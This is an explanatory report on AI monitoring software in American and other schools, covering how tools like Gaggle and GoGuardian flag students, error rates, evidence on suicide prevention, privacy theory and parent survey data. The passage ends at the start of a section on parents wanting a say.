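# AI monitoring of students: how parents see it and whether explaining it changes their minds

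## How AI monitoring works in schools

AI monitoring software in schools automatically records and analyses what students do, say, write or look like, and shows the results to other people, usually staff. American schools adopted it widely over the past decade, mostly hoping to catch early signs of suicide and violence. Vendors elsewhere sell similar products. Senso's *Safeguarding, Classroom Management and IT Tools for Schools* reports more than 12,000 customer schools in 30 countries.

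The companies that sell these tools present them as a way to help students. Gaggle, a large American vendor, tells parents and students in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* that its product is "not in place to be used punitively". Critics call the same products surveillance, meaning monitoring that people see as meant to judge or control them. Whether a statement like Gaggle's reassures parents depends partly on what the tools do with children's data and how often they make mistakes.

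### The kinds of tool

Activity monitoring software tracks browsing, searches, messages and documents on school devices or accounts. When a student's behaviour or text may need attention, it sends an automatic alert, called a flag. Unlike a web filter, which only blocks pages, it links what it finds to a named student and passes it on. American families are likely to encounter this software. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) cites a survey in which nine of ten secondary teachers said their schools used it. One product, Gaggle, covers about 1,500 districts and 6 million students, according to Fortune (2025).

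Weapon-detection software analyses live camera feeds and alerts officials when an object looks like a gun. Face recognition software matches the people on camera against stored images.

Other systems try to infer attention or emotion from facial expressions, body language or brain waves picked up by a headset. According to *Integration of AI in STEM Education, Addressing Ethical Challenges in K-12 Settings* (2025), supporters expect lessons that adapt to the student and earlier notice of distress, but the algorithms often misread people. *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (2026) illustrates how often such a system can interrupt students. In a course with video lessons and a webcam check on the learner's face, the system logged 14,529 events for 448 students, nearly all of them face-recognition flags. The median student had 20 and the most flagged had 253. The error rate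 can't be calculated from these counts because the system logged only the moments when it raised a flag, but two students described flags for a missing face or a second face when nothing had happened. Four students who dropped out named the monitoring as their main reason, including two for whom the system had worked as designed.

Some AI monitoring tools use audio. A classroom recorder can turn a lesson into text for software to analyse, and some American schools have put listening devices in bathrooms to detect gunshots or calls for help. Motorola, which makes the devices, says they store no audio. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes how one student hacked his school's device and used it to eavesdrop live. Motorola fixed the flaw with an update.

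Exam proctoring software monitors a student during a test. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes lockdown browsers, which keep the student from opening anything else, and webcams that track eye movements. For written work, an AI-text detector estimates whether AI wrote the finished text, and process tracking records the student's keystrokes, pastes, drafts and writing time. Students repeatedly express fear of being wrongly accused in the Reddit posts collected in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026).

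Schools can use the same recording for different purposes. Developmental use means using the results only to give the monitored person feedback, while evaluative use means using them to grade, rank, accuse or discipline. A webcam system that privately tells a student her attention drifted is being used developmentally, but the use becomes evaluative if her teacher gets the same log and takes marks off for it. Safety monitoring doesn't fit neatly into either category. A counsellor who calls a student in after the software flags something is neither giving feedback on schoolwork nor punishing the student. The use becomes evaluative if the school disciplines the student for what the software found.

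### From a typed phrase to a phone call

A student at home at nine in the evening might type into a school Google Doc that he doesn't want to be here any more. This could be a diary entry, a line for a short story or a complaint about homework.

Some monitoring software runs on the school laptop or in its browser. Other programs connect directly to the school's Google or Microsoft accounts, so they can monitor activity in those accounts on any device. GoGuardian (2026), another large vendor, announced such a connection for Google Docs in July 2026 and listed personal smartphones among the devices it covers. Lawrence Public Schools, a district in Kansas, tells families that Gaggle cannot monitor a home computer or phone, but also that it monitors everything a student does while logged in to a district account, wherever the student is. Both statements can be true, but a parent who remembers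 only the first may not realize that Gaggle still monitors the district account when a student uses it on a home computer.

At this point the text is on computers and no person has read it, but errors are already possible. The software can flag a student for someone else's words. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, describes a Lawrence student whom the software flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The software can also capture text that a student deletes. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it, but the monitoring program had already picked it up. A fellow student said the two were gone about five minutes later.

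Next the software scores the text. Gaggle combines keywords with machine learning. *Beyond the Classroom*, an article from Northwestern University's law school, describes a proprietary list of blocked words that covers profanity, self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs. Bark, a competitor, trained a neural network on millions of posts that its reviewers had labelled. Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) put the accuracy of Bark's severe suicide and self-harm alerts above 95% in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*.

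Accuracy is a poor guide when a monitoring program is looking for something rare. Suppose a program classifies 95% of alarming documents and 95% of harmless ones correctly, and one document in 10,000 is alarming. Out of a million documents, it will flag 95 of the 100 alarming ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. Each of those 50,000 flags is a false positive, meaning that the student did nothing the system looks for. These numbers are invented, and a real product may do much better, but they show why some vendors have people review flags before they reach the school.

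At Gaggle, a member of the company's safety team reads the flagged sentence and the text around it, then either dismisses it or passes it to a colleague, who sorts it by type and urgency. Gaggle says it anonymises student information, which gives the student some privacy but makes the judgement harder, since the reviewer can't know whether the student always writes like this. GoGuardian (2026) advertises that its staff take under three and a half minutes on average to receive an alert about active planning, review it and contact the people a district has chosen. Under an undated copy of Gaggle's severity rubric, reviewers err on the side of caution when they are uncertain. That rule is sensible if a missed suicide is the worst outcome, but it will also send more false positives to schools.

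Gaggle reports that about 0.0036% of the items it scans become incidents that an adult should know about, and that it asks police for a wellness check in roughly 0.41% of those incidents. The company also cites about 10 billion items in one school year. If the figures are from the same year, they amount to some 360,000 incidents and almost 1,500 calls to the police.

The alert then reaches the school, by email if the reviewer thinks it can wait and by phone if not. A principal, counsellor or other official on the district's contact list now sees the student's name, and often much more than the sentence that triggered the alert. For a flagged Google Doc, GoGuardian supplies a snapshot of the content and a link to the original. For alerts from web browsing, GoGuardian's *Rationale Tab Updates* (2021) describes a screen that shows the student's browsing history, earlier alerts and all the words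 on the page, with the suspicious ones highlighted.

In *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, Gaggle advertises less than 1% false positives. Lurye reports on data that the Associated Press obtained from Lawrence through a public records request. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. The district later adjusted its settings, and the product may have improved since. Still, a gap that wide suggests that the company and the school count different things as false positives. For example, a reviewer may correctly flag violence in a student's writing that the principal recognizes as only a story.

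Some school staff value the monitoring even when alerts turn out to be minor or false alarms. Fortune reported that nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about a tenth of the district, were the subject of a Gaggle alert within a year. A counsellor there welcomed even the minor alerts as a chance to meet students she didn't know. According to Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024), GoGuardian's service phoned Meghan Feby, an elementary school counsellor, because a pupil had searched for "how to die". The child was looking for information and was in no danger, but Feby still valued the program because it had helped her intervene in other cases.

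What happens to our student depends on the official. A counsellor may talk to him the next morning, or someone may ring his parents that night. If nobody at the district answers after three attempts and a life seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle contacts the police itself. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes districts that often rely on local police to check on students after hours. A mistake is much more serious at this stage. According to Lurye's figures, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. A flag can also lead to discipline or arrest.

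Human review of alerts helps only if people wait for the result before acting. In 2025 a camera system in Baltimore County flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible weapon. A school police officer checked the alert and found no threat, but by then the principal had phoned for help. According to Ray and Boitey, armed police aimed their guns at the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, and handcuffed him on his knees.

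Gaggle deletes harmless material after 30 days but keeps records of incidents until the student leaves the district, the contract ends or the district asks Gaggle to delete them. Stored records can also reach people who were never meant to see them. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records of flagged content, officials accidentally sent links to screenshots of students' writing, some of it about suicide attempts. The links had no password, so anyone who had one could open it, according to the New West Record.

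### What 14 companies say about their products

Most of the detail above comes from Gaggle and GoGuardian, and other vendors work differently. O'Daffer and colleagues surveyed the websites of American monitoring companies. They found 169 candidates by searching a database of government purchases and an index of educational technology. They kept the 14 companies that sold monitoring to schools, tied alerts to individual students and were still in business. They collected the websites' contents between February and June 2024. Two coders separately labelled each site on 40 points, then discussed their differences until they agreed on every label.

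| What the company reports | Companies, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitors messages, email or documents | 12 (86%) |
| Monitors browsing and searches | 11 (79%) |
| Monitors social media | 7 (50%) |
| Monitors around the clock, in any location | 12 (86%) |
| Uses AI to flag student activity | 10 (71%) |
| Has a human team to review flags | 6 (43%) |
| Monitors some activity on students' own phones | 5 (36%) |
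| Offers parents a platform with their child's alerts | 6 (43%) |
| Gives individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score | 4 (29%) |

The remaining four companies also automate their flags but don't explain how. Only one of the 14 published its prices.

The table records what companies say on their websites, which are marketing, and their products may work differently. The counts are also slightly unreliable as a record of what the companies say. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, although Gaggle describes two rounds of human review and advertises a human check on every alert. Counting Gaggle would raise the share of companies with human reviewers from 43% to half. The websites can confuse even careful readers. Gaggle, for example, tells parents in one answer that it does not monitor web browsers, and in another that it monitors web activity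 in Safari, Edge and Chrome.

### Whether safety monitoring works

Schools buy the software largely because they are short of staff. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes administrators turning to technology because they lack the money and staff to handle a youth suicide crisis. An official from the Littleton school district told EdTech Magazine (2025) that digital activity became the main way to reach struggling students when the pandemic kept them out of school buildings. The district has had two student suicides since the pandemic, down from six. The official rightly credited no single cause, since numbers that small can vary a lot by chance.

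Vendors credit their alerts with protecting large numbers of students. Gaggle says its alerts helped save 1,408 students in the 2020–21 school year. GoGuardian (2025) estimates that its safety product, Beacon, "prevented" 18,623 students from physical harm. According to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students its alerts had notified schools about. The estimate is right only if every alert was correct and every one of those students would otherwise have come to harm. Government Technology's *FETC26* reports that Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union called a similar vendor figure of 1,562 students "a scam".

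The best statistical evidence for a benefit comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint from April 2025. It compares 65 American counties with sustained Beacon use to 1,236 others through difference-in-differences, a method that measures how the gap between two groups changes after one of them adopts something. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower on average in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained after adjustment for population and region.

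That would be a very large effect, but it is not known how much of it the software caused. Districts choose to buy Beacon, and those that keep using it may also be the ones that hired counsellors or came through the pandemic in better shape. County figures can't show whether any of the students who lived had ever set off an alert. The preprint itself states that causal inference is limited. GoGuardian (2025) introduces the result with the words "We analyzed", which suggests the company did at least part of the research.

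Sumner and colleagues, who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and at Bark, compared 227 students who had set off a severe suicide or self-harm alert with 1,135 matched schoolmates who had not. Students who had earlier set off at least five of eight other types of alert, such as bullying, depression and drugs, had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert compared with students who had set off none (95% confidence interval 34 to 180). But the severe alerts also came from Bark's software, checked by reviewers, and the researchers did not follow the students to see who attempted suicide or whether a school's response helped.

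School staff and health care providers interviewed by RAND researchers described cases in which the tools had succeeded, K-12 Dive reports. Programs that scan millions of students will probably find some who are in danger, but that doesn't show whether fewer students die as a result. An investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, carried in The Independent, found no independent study that showed a measurable drop in suicide or violence. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in January 2025 that there was not enough data to tell how well the tools identify students at risk. RAND researchers writing in Time noted a lack of data on how many at-risk students the software misses, what schools and police do after an alert, and how the student fares. RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux also doubted that extra alerts would do much to prevent suicide in a school without enough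 counsellors to answer them.

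## What makes people call monitoring surveillance

Schools have always monitored children, and people usually don't mind. Teachers walk between the desks, mark essays and write home about students' work. In this report, monitoring counts as surveillance when people think it is meant to judge or control them.

Some researchers define surveillance more broadly. In *Smart technology in the classroom*, a review of earlier research, Garshi, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020) define it as continuous observation used to gather information and to influence and manage people. They add that schools used to do this mainly through teachers, hall monitors, attendance lists and grades. This definition is consistent, but it can't explain why a parent who is glad to have teachers supervising the playground objects to software.

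Supervision, assessment and feedback are ordinary school activities that come close to surveillance. In supervision, a responsible adult watches children to keep them safe and orderly, usually without recording anything. Assessment judges work that a student has handed in for that purpose. Feedback goes back to the student to help her improve. Any of these can start to feel like surveillance when it goes beyond its usual limits, for example when supervision continues at home in the evening or assessment covers sentences the student deleted before handing in her work.

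People can also be wrong about how they are monitored. In research that Garshi and colleagues reviewed, students at schools with security cameras compared their school to a prison, and some suspected that there were cameras in the toilets or hidden cameras that recorded their voices. Other students may not feel watched even though software scans every document they write.

### Contextual integrity

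The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory that helps to explain these reactions. Under contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting. A pupil's doctor can know about her medication, and so can the school nurse, but the same fact on a classroom noticeboard would be an outrage. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, list the theory's five parameters:

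- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the type of information
- the conditions of transfer, such as consent, confidentiality or a limit on use

When one of these changes, the new flow of information may break a norm and needs a closer look. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory works less well for new technology, because norms differ between societies and change over time, and there may be no settled norm yet for something like a recording of every keystroke.

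Suppose a 15-year-old writes a history essay in a program that tracks her writing process. The record shows that she pasted in two paragraphs, deleted an angry sentence about her teacher and finished at one in the morning.

At first only the student can open this draft history. She is both its subject and its recipient, the program is the sender, and the company behind the program stores the history for her. Hardly anyone would call this surveillance, since it is more like a runner using a watch to track her own runs.

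Now the recipient of the same history is her teacher, who uses it to advise her on the essay. Teachers often read drafts, so part of this flow fits an existing norm. But they don't normally learn from a draft when the student went to bed, or what she typed and then deleted.

Next, the teacher puts the history in a discipline file. If no one else reads it, the recipient is the same and only the conditions of transfer have changed, because the teacher received the history in order to help and is now using it as evidence. The pasted paragraphs may have come from the student's own notes, but the student now has to prove that. In a real school, other staff would probably read the file too, which makes it harder to tell which change a parent is objecting to.

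In a final case, the company keeps a copy of the private history to train AI. It already held the data, but on the condition that it stored them for the student, and that condition has changed. (One could also count the company as a new recipient, since it now uses what it previously only stored.) Nobody is judging or controlling the student, so this isn't surveillance in the sense used here. Her parents may still be furious, because they agreed to schoolwork, the company gets the benefit, and it may be hard to remove her writing from a finished model. Assuring them that nobody is spying on their child doesn't address these objections.

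The program records the same keystrokes in all four cases, so parents can't give a useful answer if they are surveyed only on whether they mind software that records how children write.

Consent is one possible condition of transfer, but it isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues mention a Swedish high school that was fined in 2019 for unnecessarily using face recognition to take attendance, even though it had obtained consent.

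### Signals that students can't control

Some systems may make people uneasy because they record things people can't help doing. A student has much less control over where her eyes go than over what she types.

Seo, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on learner–instructor interaction in online learning*, interviewed 12 university students and 11 instructors during the pandemic, all with recent experience of online courses. Each participant read and discussed 11 short storyboards about possible AI systems. All 12 students said that eye tracking would make them anxious. One worried about having "accidentally cheated" by looking the wrong way in a quiz. Ten students were uncomfortable with software that would read emotions from their faces and alert the instructor when a particular student seemed distressed or unengaged.

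Yet 11 of the 12 liked another system that used their faces. It would copy a student's expressions and body language onto a cartoon avatar that the instructor could see in place of the video. Both systems pass involuntary expressions to the instructor. With the avatar, the instructor works out what a frown means, while the emotion software interprets the frown itself and singles the student out. Seo and colleagues suggest that this interpretation may be what makes a system feel invasive. But ten of the students disliked turning their cameras on in class, so they may have welcomed the avatar mainly as a way to avoid that.

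Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, ran a larger test with 132 students at Australian universities. The students watched six short videos of a learning program that offers help to someone who is stuck. Two did not mention monitoring. In the other four, the students learned that AI was observing them, either by following their gaze to detect attention or by reading their faces to detect emotion. After each video, they rated how the system would affect their learning and how it would make them feel.

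The researchers expected gaze tracking to bother students less than emotion detection, because it seems less personal and has a clearer link to learning. But feelings about the two were nearly the same, averaging 1.94 for gaze tracking and 1.97 for emotion detection on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more positive. Both rely on involuntary signals, and no video described a system that used something students control, such as the time they spend on a task. The experiment therefore can't show that students object to involuntary signals in particular. One participant proposed an alternative that would compare completion times and offer a hint without anyone knowing.

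Involuntary signals are easier to misread and harder to dispute than typed text. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025) asked current and recent university students in China and Australia to finish stories about classrooms where AI observes everyone, and analysed 65 stories. In one, the system reports that a student is bored when he is exhausted from a late shift. In another, it detects a lack of confidence in the lecture, but the student is nervous because his crush is sitting nearby. Participants in the 2026 experiment had similar worries about themselves. One autistic student expected to attract unnecessary attention because of unusual facial expressions and eye contact. Students can explain a flagged sentence in an essay, but it is much harder for them to prove that they weren't bored when they looked bored.

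Still, involuntary signals can't fully explain why people call monitoring surveillance. Most of the software described earlier monitors what students type and search for, and critics call that surveillance too.

### A machine or a teacher

Students' answers about who should judge them seem contradictory. One of the 12 students Seo and colleagues interviewed was happy to ask an AI teaching assistant a stupid question because "The AI won't judge me". All 12 thought such systems would lead them to ask more questions.

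The experiment by Han and colleagues points the same way. In half of the videos the program showed a hint on the screen, and in the other half it announced that a teacher would come over to help. These are the average ratings for feelings:

| What the program does | No monitoring mentioned | AI observes gaze or face |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a hint | 3.47 | 2.21 |
| Sends a teacher | 2.26 | 1.70 |

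Sending a teacher lowered students' ratings by 1.21 points even when the video didn't mention monitoring. Using a camera to monitor their gaze or face lowered the rating for a private hint by about as much (1.26 points), so students disliked a hint with monitoring roughly as much as a teacher's visit without a camera.

The comparison between hints and teachers is the more reliable of the two because the researchers randomised the order of those videos. The videos without monitoring always came first, so students may have rated the later ones lower by contrast, or because they guessed what the researchers expected. Every student rated all six videos, but the statistical tests treated the ratings as if they came from different people, so the reported significance levels are not exact. Still, a drop of more than a point on a five-point scale is large.

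In their written comments, 25 participants mentioned embarrassment or being judged by others. Some feared that classmates would see who was struggling, and one thought this could lead to bullying. Others wanted to decide for themselves when they needed help. One pointed out that university students are adults. This participant found it a little patronising for a computer to assume they needed help, and objected to it calling a teacher over.

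School pupils seem to see their teachers differently. For *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) held individual sessions in Germany with 15 teachers and 16 pupils aged 12 to 18. They went through eight storyboards about AI in the classroom with each participant. In four of them the student controlled something, such as the choice of tasks or who could see learning data, and in the other four the AI did. Each storyboard had a good and a bad ending, to avoid pushing participants towards one view.

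The pupils generally trusted their teachers more than AI to understand what they needed. They were willing to let their own teacher see their learning data so that the teacher could help them, but they didn't want their parents or classmates to see it. Some vendors' products let parents see their child's alerts, and schools that use this feature to reassure parents may make the child feel more closely watched. The German sample is small, and the storyboards were about tutoring software, so it isn't clear that the pupils would say the same about alerts for suicide risk.

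The teachers wanted access to pupils' data. One with 15 years' experience expected struggling pupils to refuse, which would leave the teacher with an overview of only those who were doing well. Many teachers also worried about too much monitoring, but they were generally reluctant to give pupils full control over who sees the data, which the pupils would have preferred. Pupils also wanted to know what the system shared, with whom and for what use, and some teachers agreed that openness would win pupils over. But one teacher thought a boy might work under less pressure if he didn't know that the system would notify his teacher.

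The two groups of students may disagree less than they seem to, because the university students preferred a machine for small, private help that they might be embarrassed to need, while the German pupils preferred a teacher when someone had to understand them or make a decision. Age probably matters too, since school pupils see the same teachers every day and may know them far better than undergraduates know their lecturers. But a familiar person is reassuring only if the relationship is good. A 16-year-old in Germany avoided talking to a teacher they disliked, and a teacher with 28 years' experience said that fear of AI monitoring depends on how much pupils trust the teacher.

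Having a human make the decision doesn't remove the machine's influence either. The students who wrote stories for Han and colleagues wanted teachers to be able to overrule the AI, but they also feared that a low predicted grade would shape the teacher's opinion in advance, which one student called a "verdict before trial". In one story, a lecturer refuses to raise a mark and then cites the system's report as neutral support for a decision he had already made. Interviews and stories can't measure how strong these preferences are. Experiments that compare algorithmic with human monitoring, discussed under "Does describing a tool as a learning aid reduce fear?", come closer.

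### What happens afterwards

People's reactions also depend on how the watcher intends to use the results. The best evidence comes from adults in ordinary public places. Zhang and colleagues followed 123 people in Pittsburgh for ten days in 2019. A phone app tracked where they went, and when they visited a shop, gym or workplace, it described a camera system that could plausibly operate there. The descriptions varied in the system's purpose, whether it identified people, how long it kept the data and whether anyone else would receive the data. Participants had to answer two questions about these details correctly before giving an opinion. They judged 2,328 scenarios in all, about 19 each.

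The system's purpose was most strongly associated with whether people would allow it. Compared with a security camera without analysis software, the odds that people would refuse were 23.5 times as high for a system that predicts productivity at work and 29 times as high for one that predicts health. Sharing the data with others also made people less comfortable.

*Understanding People's Privacy Attitudes Towards Video Analytics Technologies*, an earlier write-up of the same study by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, gives the raw percentages. People would have allowed an ordinary security camera in 67% of cases and a productivity system in only 22%. Three other purposes all involved recognizing individual faces, yet acceptance was 52% for spotting known criminals, 40% for replacing an ID card and 28% for tracking attendance. One plausible reason is that most people don't expect a search for criminals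 to have consequences for them, whereas an attendance system is used to judge everyone on camera.

The study can't fully separate purpose from the other parameters. The health scenarios, for example, included predictions for insurance companies, so some people may have objected to the recipient rather than the purpose. The participants were also fairly young and highly educated, and 82% had no children under 18 at home. They answered about themselves, in places they could mostly choose to avoid. A parent thinking about a child who has to attend school might put more weight on safety, or might be less forgiving of monitoring. The finding that purpose matters probably applies to schools better than any of the percentages do.

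One participant was willing to give up some privacy for public safety but expected the data to "stay within that original use". The draft history in the discipline file was used beyond its original purpose, even though the teacher had every right to see it.

Students can object to monitoring even when its consequences are unofficial. In the videos that Han and colleagues showed, nobody lost marks or got into trouble. When camera monitoring led the teacher to come and help, students still gave that version the lowest rating of all. The kind purpose was evidently not enough to make the monitoring welcome, and it is unknown whether it helped at all, because no video showed a teacher using the information to punish someone.

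The same students then compared six possible concerns, two at a time. One was having no say in whether and how the technology is used, which they chose in 515 of the 660 comparisons that included it (78%). Another was that the technology wouldn't help students learn, which they chose only 40% of the time. They were also more concerned about a system that shared their emotional states with others, including teachers, than about a data breach.

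These priorities limit what an explanation can do. A mother may assume that a draft history will go into a discipline file. If the school truthfully tells her that only her daughter can open it, she has good reason to relax. But if she objects because her daughter can't refuse the monitoring, telling her that the tool supports learning doesn't address her objection.

### Whether comfort is a guide to harm

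All of these studies ask people how they feel, and people get used to being watched. A child who has had a monitored laptop since the age of six may never think about it, but a false positive would be just as serious, and a stored record could still reach the wrong person. On this view, comfort is a poor guide to harm, because complaints could fade over time even if schools changed nothing.

The Pittsburgh study gives the objection some support. Zhang and colleagues found that people became less surprised by the scenarios over the ten days, and 44% of those who had originally wanted a notification every time ended up preferring fewer. One participant said they felt "desensitized", while another wanted constant reminders so as not to become complacent.

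But people also became slightly more likely to refuse the systems as the days went on. One interviewee said he answered quickly at first, then started to think properly after several similar questions, and by the last few days was consistently refusing certain uses. So people can get used to an idea without accepting it. However, ten days of imagining cameras is weak evidence of how people would react to real ones over several years. The app also kept asking people for their opinion, which school software rarely does.

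Comfort with a tool can't show that it is safe, but discomfort is still useful evidence, especially early on, because it can reveal which flows of information break a norm before people stop noticing. Discomfort can also do harm itself. Students in the experiment by Han and colleagues expected to pretend to pay attention instead of concentrating, and one talked of coming to class in a mask and sunglasses or not coming at all. For other harms, schools need other evidence, such as how often flags are wrong, who reads them and what happens to the student next. A reassuring explanation that makes parents less afraid doesn't show that the software is safer, since it may work exactly as it did before.

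## What parents think of school monitoring

Most American parents are comfortable with schools monitoring what students do online, and most are also concerned about the privacy of the data that schools hold on their children. These findings are compatible because polls ask separately whether parents know about monitoring, support it, worry about it and want a say in it. A parent who knows nothing about the software can still like the idea of it, worry about hackers and want to be consulted.

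Most of the figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington that campaigns for digital rights. It has surveyed parents, teachers and students regularly since 2020. Its recent parent surveys include only parents with children in grades 6 to 12.

### Knowing about monitoring

CDT defines student activity monitoring for its participants as technology that tracks what students do online, such as their logins, searches, emails or screens. The definition doesn't mention AI and would include a teacher checking students' screens from her own laptop, so the figures cover more than AI monitoring.

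In the summer of 2024, 88% of teachers and 85% of students said their school monitored students, according to CDT's *Out of Step* (2025). Only 45% of the 1,028 parents said their child's school did, down from 58% a year earlier, while 35% weren't sure and 20% said it didn't. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) repeated the question in the summer of 2025, and 89% of teachers, 87% of students and 50% of 1,018 parents said yes. The other parents split evenly between "no" and "not sure".

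CDT didn't recruit the teachers and parents from the same schools, so nobody can check an individual parent's answer. But if 89% of the parents had a child at a school that monitors students, then at least 39% of all parents didn't know about the monitoring, and more than half of those who answered "no" were wrong.

Parents know more about web filters than about monitoring software. In 2024, 74% knew that their child's school blocked some websites. A child may well complain at home about a blocked page, but families usually see no sign of monitoring software until it flags something.

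Many mothers are also unsure what happens to their children's data. *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,290 American mothers that the research firm Count on Mothers ran in October and November 2025. About 39% either didn't know that technology tools collected their children's data or didn't understand how the tracking worked. Another 41% tried to keep up but had gaps in their knowledge. Only one in five said they understood the privacy risks of AI tools and could protect their child's data.

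There are signs of the same gap in England. In *Views and Needs of Students, Parents, and Teachers on Closed-Circuit Television*, Chantziara, Craddock and colleagues (2023) held interviews and focus groups with eight parents, eight teachers and six students aged 12 to 16 about tracing COVID-19 contacts with face recognition cameras, proximity trackers or access cards. The parents seemed to know little about the cameras that schools already had, while most of the students knew about them. The researchers recruited the families partly through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

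### Supporting it

CDT asks parents how comfortable they "are" or "would be" with their child's school monitoring students' activity. In 2024, 62% of parents were comfortable (28% very and 35% somewhat, with the difference due to rounding) and 19% were uncomfortable. Among students, 49% were comfortable and 31% uncomfortable. A year earlier, 68% of parents and 52% of students were comfortable.

The decline did not continue in 2025, when Laird and colleagues found that around 60% of both parents and students were comfortable with monitoring. The gap between the two groups shrank from 13 percentage points to 6. The 2024 figures are therefore out of date as evidence that young people are turning against monitoring.

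Parents who say they are comfortable with monitoring may also just not mind it, which is weaker than supporting it. CDT asked its question without describing what a flag can lead to. In 2024, 49% of teachers at schools with monitoring said a student had got into trouble for something it picked up online, and 24% said the police or a school officer had contacted a student. Parents may answer differently depending on whether they imagine the software catching a suicide note or putting their son in detention for swearing.

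Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity*, did ask about support. Their survey dates from October 2019, before the pandemic and before ChatGPT, and it covered software that scans students' public posts on social media. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point:

| Group | Number of people | Average support |
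|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 77 | 4.92 |
| Parents of 14- to 22-year-olds | 205 | 4.91 |
| School administrators | 41 | 4.76 |
| Young adults aged 18 to 22 | 206 | 3.84 |

Parents were about as favourable to monitoring as school staff, but the parents' average was just below "somewhat agree". The young adults' average was close to neutral, though most of their written comments were strongly for or against monitoring. They also saw less benefit and more risk than the other groups. About 35% of them mentioned privacy in their comments, compared with 13% of parents.

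The difference may arise because parents fear the disaster that monitoring is meant to prevent, while young people imagine being watched. One young adult called the idea "anxiety-inducing" and planned to give up social media if it happened. But the young people surveyed were not the parents' own children, and most had probably left school, so the survey can't show how often a parent and child in the same family disagree.

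Young people aren't always more worried than adults. The six English students were less concerned about their privacy than the parents and teachers were. They may have been used to cameras in corridors, which, unlike social media monitoring, don't track them outside school. With so few students, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Worrying about it

In 2025, 69% of parents told CDT they were concerned about the privacy and security of the data their child's school may collect and store. The figure was also 69% in 2021, then 61% in 2022, 73% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. Notices of data breaches explain a little of this variation. In 2024, 86% of parents whose school had notified them of a breach were concerned, compared with 56% of other parents. But overall concern fell by thirteen points between 2023 and 2024, and the share of parents who had received a notice fell by only eight,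 enough to account for two or three of those points. A change from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that parents have changed their minds.

Many parents are concerned about things they accept, so a parent who reports concern isn't necessarily opposed. Of the parents CDT surveyed in 2024, 62% were comfortable with monitoring and 60% were concerned about data privacy, so at least 22% were both.

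Parents who say they are concerned about a school policy may still support it, as phone bans show. Laird and colleagues found that 52% of parents were concerned about their child's school banning phones during the day. In a telephone poll of 1,005 Americans that same summer, 86% supported some kind of ban (PDK International, *CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities*, 2025). PDK, an association of educators, polled the general public and not only parents, but parents' views are unlikely to have been completely different. A mother can want phones out of the classroom and still worry about reaching her daughter in an emergency.

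Parents' concern about phone bans is a rough baseline for the other items on CDT's list. Parents were less concerned about weapon detection (43%) and face recognition cameras (48%) than about phone bans. They were more concerned about schools tracking students' location (67%), predicting which students might commit a crime or act of violence (68%) and using AI to identify students by their fingerprints or faces (69%). Since CDT used the same wording throughout, the order of the items is more informative than any single percentage.

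The PDK poll also found that 68% did not support sharing student data, such as grades, test results or personal information, with AI software. PDK attributes the figure to "respondents", but Prothero (2025), in *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*, attributes it to the parents among them. If Prothero is right, the figure is based on far fewer than 1,005 people. The finding also covers AI software in general, which could include maths tutors as well as monitoring programs.

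MassINC Polling Group's *Parents Divided as AI Rapidly Reshapes Massachusetts Classrooms* (January 2026) reports on a survey of 1,351 Massachusetts parents, conducted in October and November 2025 with funding from the Barr Foundation. More than 70% worried about threats to student data privacy, and a similar share worried about biased evaluations of students' work. Yet most parents were at least somewhat comfortable with teachers using AI, including about a third who were very comfortable.

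In a Century Foundation survey of over 2,000 registered voters in May 2026, 84% were concerned about private companies collecting and profiting from student data, K-12 Dive reports.

Parents also seem reluctant to let schools record their children's voices. *Is AI Our Ally in Early Childhood Education?* (Camparo, Pernaudet and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 208 parents, teachers and members of the public about AI for young children. Parents were less willing than early educators to share children's audio data, which partly explained their lower support for AI in early education. It is unclear whether parents oppose the AI because they don't want the recordings, or refuse the recordings because they already distrust AI.

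### Wanting a say

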